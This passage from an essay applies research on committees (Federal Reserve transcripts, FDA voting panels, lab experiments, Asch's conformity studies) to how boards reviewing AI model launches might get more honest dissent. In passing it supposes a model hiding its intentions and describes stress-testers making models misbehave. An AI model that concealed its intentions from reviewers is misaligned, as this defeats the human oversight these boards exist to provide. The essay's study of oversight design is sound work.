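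A later paper by Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer finds that simply rewarding members who vote correctly is generally not enough. The size of the rewards that work reliably depends on what the committee decided and whether that decision was correct. A developer would struggle to pay such rewards for blocked launches, because it would not know which ones would have been safe.

### When the advice conflicts

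A developer designing a board from these models would get conflicting advice about its size. Midjord and colleagues warn that blame makes large committees too cautious. But in their account of Visser and Swank's model, a larger committee makes better decisions, because approving an unexpected project becomes a weaker sign that the members agreed and so does less for their reputations. The models differ in what observers know. In Visser and Swank's model, outsiders judge the committee by its decision alone, while in Midjord and colleagues' model, individual voters are blamed when a bad product reaches the public.

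Unanimity raises the same difficulty. Visser and Swank favour it when members cannot misrepresent information, because under unanimity the last member to be persuaded is the one who cares least about reputation. Midjord and colleagues favour it because it stops members from leaving others to take the blame. In Levy's model, however, secret committees vote against reforms more often when approval needs a supermajority. A developer that required unanimity for launches and kept the votes confidential might therefore get more objections than the evidence justified, depending partly on whether members had already shared what they knew.

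The models also differ on whether dissenters are better informed than their colleagues. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's debate model, when experts know how able they are, the able ones report honestly, while the weaker ones sometimes abandon unpopular evidence and repeat what everyone expects. Someone who contradicts an earlier speaker is then more likely than usual to be able, so the board should take the objection seriously.

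Andina-Díaz, García-Martínez and Glynia (2024) reach almost the opposite conclusion about referees for academic journals. Able referees are honest, but weaker ones have an incentive to reject good papers. This incentive grows with the referee's reputation, and anonymity reduces it. An eminent adviser who objects to a launch may therefore have noticed something that others missed, or may be protecting a reputation for high standards. Nobody can tell which from the vote alone, though the adviser's reasons might make it clear.

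Laboratory experiments can test some of these predictions by controlling what observers see. For example, Renes and Visser (2019), in *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, found that decisions were more distorted when committees could not make statements about themselves.

More dissent can therefore make a board's decisions better or worse. In the threshold model, stopping a launch with a 10% risk of serious harm gives the reviewer an average loss of 0.8, because the benefits lost outweigh the harm avoided. Allowing a launch with a 50% risk gives an average loss of 4. One missed objection at 50% is as bad as five needless ones at 10%, so a developer with these numbers should tolerate some excess caution. If the loss from blocking a safe launch were 6 instead of 2, the average loss would be 4.4 for the needless objection and 2 for the missed one, and the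 developer would have more reason to worry about showy dissent.

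## Experiments and rule changes that test board design

When a committee changes its rules, many of its members usually stay, so researchers can compare how the same people behave under different rules. Laboratory experiments offer more control because they change only the rule. The examples in this section come from central banking, drug regulation and psychology, so applying them to AI launches takes some guesswork.

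### Publishing the discussion

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later did the same for new meetings.

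In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage compared what members said between 1989 and 1997, before and after this discovery. Alan Greenspan, the chair, would propose an interest rate and then ask for the other members' views. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. Their votes did not change, because the Federal Reserve had published those all along.

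Members also became less likely to argue against Greenspan's proposal and then vote for it. The transcripts would have exposed the contradiction, and some members seem to have avoided it by dropping the argument. Vote counts alone would not show this change. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first estimated that members voiced disagreement about the short-term interest rate roughly 30% of the time, while the official dissent rate was 7.5%. She later corrected her estimates of voiced disagreement downwards but said her conclusions still held.

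On a committee with a dominant chair, a member's arguments may matter more than their vote. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) examines transcripts of the same committee from 1966 to 1990. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), UT Austin's summary of the work, the final decision reflected the chair's preferred policy change almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences had little effect. A member who wanted a different rate therefore had to persuade the chair. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably have to do the same, since its chair makes the group's final decisions.

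Publication may also have made members prepare better. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to sort members' statements by topic, then compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members' reputations are less established, so publication should affect them more. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole committee at once, such as a recession, which a simple before-and-after study cannot do.

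The committee first discussed the economy, for which members prepared in advance. Here, publication led newcomers to use about 48% more numbers, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion that followed, where members had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they asked about 52% fewer questions and made 34% fewer statements. Their estimated chance of voicing dissent fell by about 3 percentage points. (The percentages are relative to the average member before publication.)

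The finding on dissent is the least secure of these. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members talked about. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed, the difference between newer and longer-serving members was not statistically significant.

Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what other members said later, to judge whether better preparation outweighed the greater caution. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. This suggests they brought more useful information, though members can take up a colleague's topic for other reasons. Hansen and colleagues say the result does not by itself show that interest-rate decisions improved. Publishing the discussion appears to have reduced voiced dissent, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

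Committee members might have moved their disagreements to private conversations. Greenspan met the Washington-based governors one by one before meetings, at least for a time, but these private meetings are unlikely to explain the main results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded those governors from the analysis. The committee also largely followed the spirit of an American law that requires federal bodies to make decisions in public view. Reviewers at an AI developer have no such habit and share an office chat system, so publishing their minutes might just move their objections to chat.

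### Publishing the votes

The Federal Reserve already published its votes, so its experience can't show what happens when a secretive board starts publishing them. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested this in a Zurich laboratory with 132 students. In each round, two "voters" had to work out whether a computer had chosen a blue or a red jar, while a third student observed. A quarter of voters were well informed and received a ball that always matched the jar, while the other voters' balls matched only 55% of the time. The group chose blue unless both voters voted for red.

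Voters' pay depended on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed, not on being right, which gave them something like a career concern. In some sessions, the observer saw only the group's decision. In others, the observer also saw each person's vote, and in the rest, the observer saw everything, including the voters' messages and online chat. The table shows how often the groups were wrong.

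| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer saw only the decision, poorly informed voters almost always admitted their ignorance and always deferred to a partner who claimed to be well informed. They had no reason to lie, since both voters received the same evaluation. When the observer could read the discussion, about half of the voters who claimed to be well informed were lying. Poorly informed voters deferred to such claims only about 47% of the time, partly because changing their minds would have revealed their ignorance.

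When votes were published but the discussion stayed private, about 19% of well-informed voters in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment lied to their partners about the colour they had seen, apparently to stand out from them. Publishing the votes gave each voter a separate reputation to protect, which made some of them less honest in private. Fehrler and Hughes had expected no harm from publishing the votes in this case, because voters could still pool what they knew before voting.

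Publishing votes and publishing discussion can therefore have different effects. Publishing votes commits members to a final position but still lets them try out half-formed doubts in private, while publishing discussion also exposes those doubts and any change of mind. Publishing discussion made members more agreeable at the Federal Reserve but made voters more stubborn in Zurich. One likely reason for the difference is that the Zurich voters knew how well informed they were. People who are unsure of their ability have more reason to go along with the group, as in some models of career concerns. New launch reviewers assessing an unfamiliar risk are probably more like the Federal Reserve's newcomers than the Zurich voters.

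The effect of publishing votes also depends on which decision stands when members disagree. In Zurich, a divided group kept to blue, just as a divided board would hold a model back if launches needed unanimous approval. If the Zurich pattern held for such a board, publishing votes would cut mistaken launches from 28% of unsafe models to 16%, but raise mistaken refusals from 26% of safe models to 46%. With safe and unsafe models equally common, this would be worthwhile if a mistaken launch did at least 1.6 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. But if the board had to be unanimous to stop a launch, publishing votes would lead it to approve nearly twice as many unsafe models.

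A two-person group of students is a poor guide to the size of these effects on a real board, but the experiment clearly showed that disclosure changed accuracy. It did not count objections to a proposal, so it cannot show whether disclosure raised or lowered the kind of dissent a launch board would record.

The Bank of England tries to get the benefits of disclosure with less of the harm. Hansen and colleagues describe how its rate-setters debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. A launch board could similarly discuss a model in private, then ask each member for signed reasons. The Zurich results suggest members might still hold something back in the private discussion if they knew outsiders would later compare their reasons.

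### Voting at the same time

The FDA's advisory panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first to vote, a Dr Katona, said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Under the new procedure, the experts all vote at once by pressing buttons and explain their votes afterwards.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. The panels were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old procedure and 29% under the new one. This drop alone does not prove that experts had copied one another, because the earlier drugs might have been easier to judge.

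Newham and Midjord therefore built a model of how the experts vote. Each expert has some private evidence about the drug and votes "yes" if confident enough. Some experts rely only on their own evidence, while others also consider earlier votes. Suppose an expert needs to be 58% sure to vote "yes", which is about the average in the estimates, and is only 50% sure after studying the trial data. If three colleagues vote "yes" first, the expert's confidence may rise above 58%. Newham and Midjord call the resulting "yes" a herd vote, because the expert would have voted "no" without hearing the others.

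Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the experts took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes, or roughly one per question at an average of 13 votes. One changed vote can turn a divided panel into a unanimous one. When they simulated panels that started out 80% confident in a drug, copying raised the share of unanimous votes from about 29% to 43%, which is most of the change in the real data.

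Temporary panel members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (an estimated 55% versus 38%). Both groups come from outside the FDA, so the difference may be due to experience. An AI developer that invites a different outside expert to each launch review might therefore get opinions that are less independent than if it kept the same outsiders for several years.

Simultaneous voting may also have improved the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. After the change to simultaneous voting, panels covered a wider range of topics, members asked one another a greater share of the questions, and speaking time was more equal. An expert who can't hear colleagues' votes before voting has more reason to find out what they think during the discussion.

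According to the paper, broader discussions account for most of the fall in unanimity. With the breadth of discussion controlled for, the effect of the voting rule is less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a panel that already disagrees will probably discuss more topics, so the disagreement could have caused the broader discussion. Newham and Midjord's estimate of copying does not have this problem, because it depends on the exact order of the votes. Experts probably did copy one another, and the new rule may also have improved their discussions.

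Simultaneous voting is the only rule change here with evidence about both dissent and the accuracy of real decisions. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* counts a recommendation as a mistake if the FDA later added its most serious safety warning to the drug, or if the drug left the market because it was unsafe or didn't work. Such mistakes became less common after 2007, even though panels recommended a slightly larger share of drugs. Drugs from the later years had less time to receive a warning or be withdrawn, so a simple count would overstate the new rule's benefit. The measure also omits good drugs that panels wrongly rejected. Newham and Midjord also predict better decisions, but they calculated this from their model rather than observing it.

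Simultaneous voting does not stop earlier speakers from influencing the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at divided votes on one of the FDA's medical device panels from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in sequence or simultaneously. The study left out unanimous votes, where most copying would appear, so this result does not rule out later voters following earlier ones. Early speakers may also have persuaded enough colleagues to form a majority before later members spoke. This is another reason for a launch board to collect written opinions before discussion.

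### Who knows what

Groups tend to spend their time on information that everyone already has. Suppose three reviewers all know four equally strong reasons to launch a model, and each has found two flaws that the others have missed. Every reviewer sees four points for the launch and two against, so all three favour it. Together, however, they know of six flaws, which would be enough to change their minds. If they begin by announcing their preferences, they will probably find that they agree and never mention the flaws.

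In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when nobody preferred the right candidate, and better still when somebody did. The disagreement made people discuss the candidates more thoroughly and bring up information that didn't fit their own preference.

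The experimenters created the initial disagreement, so the study shows that dissent can improve accuracy but not how to get more of it. The participants also had no managers to please. For a launch board, the result suggests that an outsider who has run different tests will be more useful than one who has read the same briefing as everyone else. Even an outsider who is wrong may help if the argument prompts colleagues to share what they know.

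A board that agrees too easily could appoint someone to argue against each launch. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more original solutions than any version of devil's advocate they tried. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had considered the other side without having to take it seriously.

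These experiments measured the ideas people came up with rather than whether their decisions were correct. An appointed critic still brings more dissent than no critic. The experiments are also a poor guide to teams like Anthropic's stress-testers, whose members look for real faults instead of playing an assigned role. A reviewer who has made a model misbehave has evidence to show the board, even if criticizing is the reviewer's assigned job.

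### One outsider or two

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a student had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Students facing the group alone went along with it about a third of the time. When one of the actors gave the right answer instead, the students made only about a quarter as many mistakes. Even an actor who gave a different wrong answer made it easier for students to disagree with the majority.

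In Asch's experiments, having a partner increased both dissent and accuracy, but accuracy rose with dissent because the majority was always wrong on the trials that counted. Asch's students could also see the right answer for themselves. A reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding its intentions can't be nearly as sure, and may give way more often. The reviewer might also risk losing their job by dissenting.

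No experiment described here has compared launch boards with different numbers of outsiders, so what follows is an inference. Suppose that an outsider notices a serious problem in 40% of unsafe models, and that outsiders who notice one object 50% of the time if they are alone in noticing it and 90% of the time if they know a colleague agrees. A board with one outsider would then hear an objection to 20% of unsafe models.

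With two outsiders who have the same expertise and notice exactly the same problems, the share of models they object to rises to about 40%. The gain would be half as large if the second outsider's support did not affect the first. Two outsiders with different expertise, who notice problems independently, also object to about 40%. At least one of them notices a problem in 64% of the models, but often only one does, and that person often keeps quiet.

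If these two outsiders met before the board did, and each could convince the other of any real problem, they would object to about 63% of unsafe models. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a developer should choose outsiders who know different things and let them talk without management present. One ally removed most of the conformity in Asch's experiments, so adding a second outsider probably increases a reviewer's willingness to object more than adding a third. A third outsider could still notice a problem the first two missed.

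However, the second outsider has to remain an ally. When a student's partner in Asch's experiment switched to the majority partway through, the student began conforming again, almost as much as without a partner. When the partner left the room with an excuse, the student's mistakes increased less. A reviewer who gives in to management may therefore discourage a like-minded colleague more than a reviewer who resigns would.
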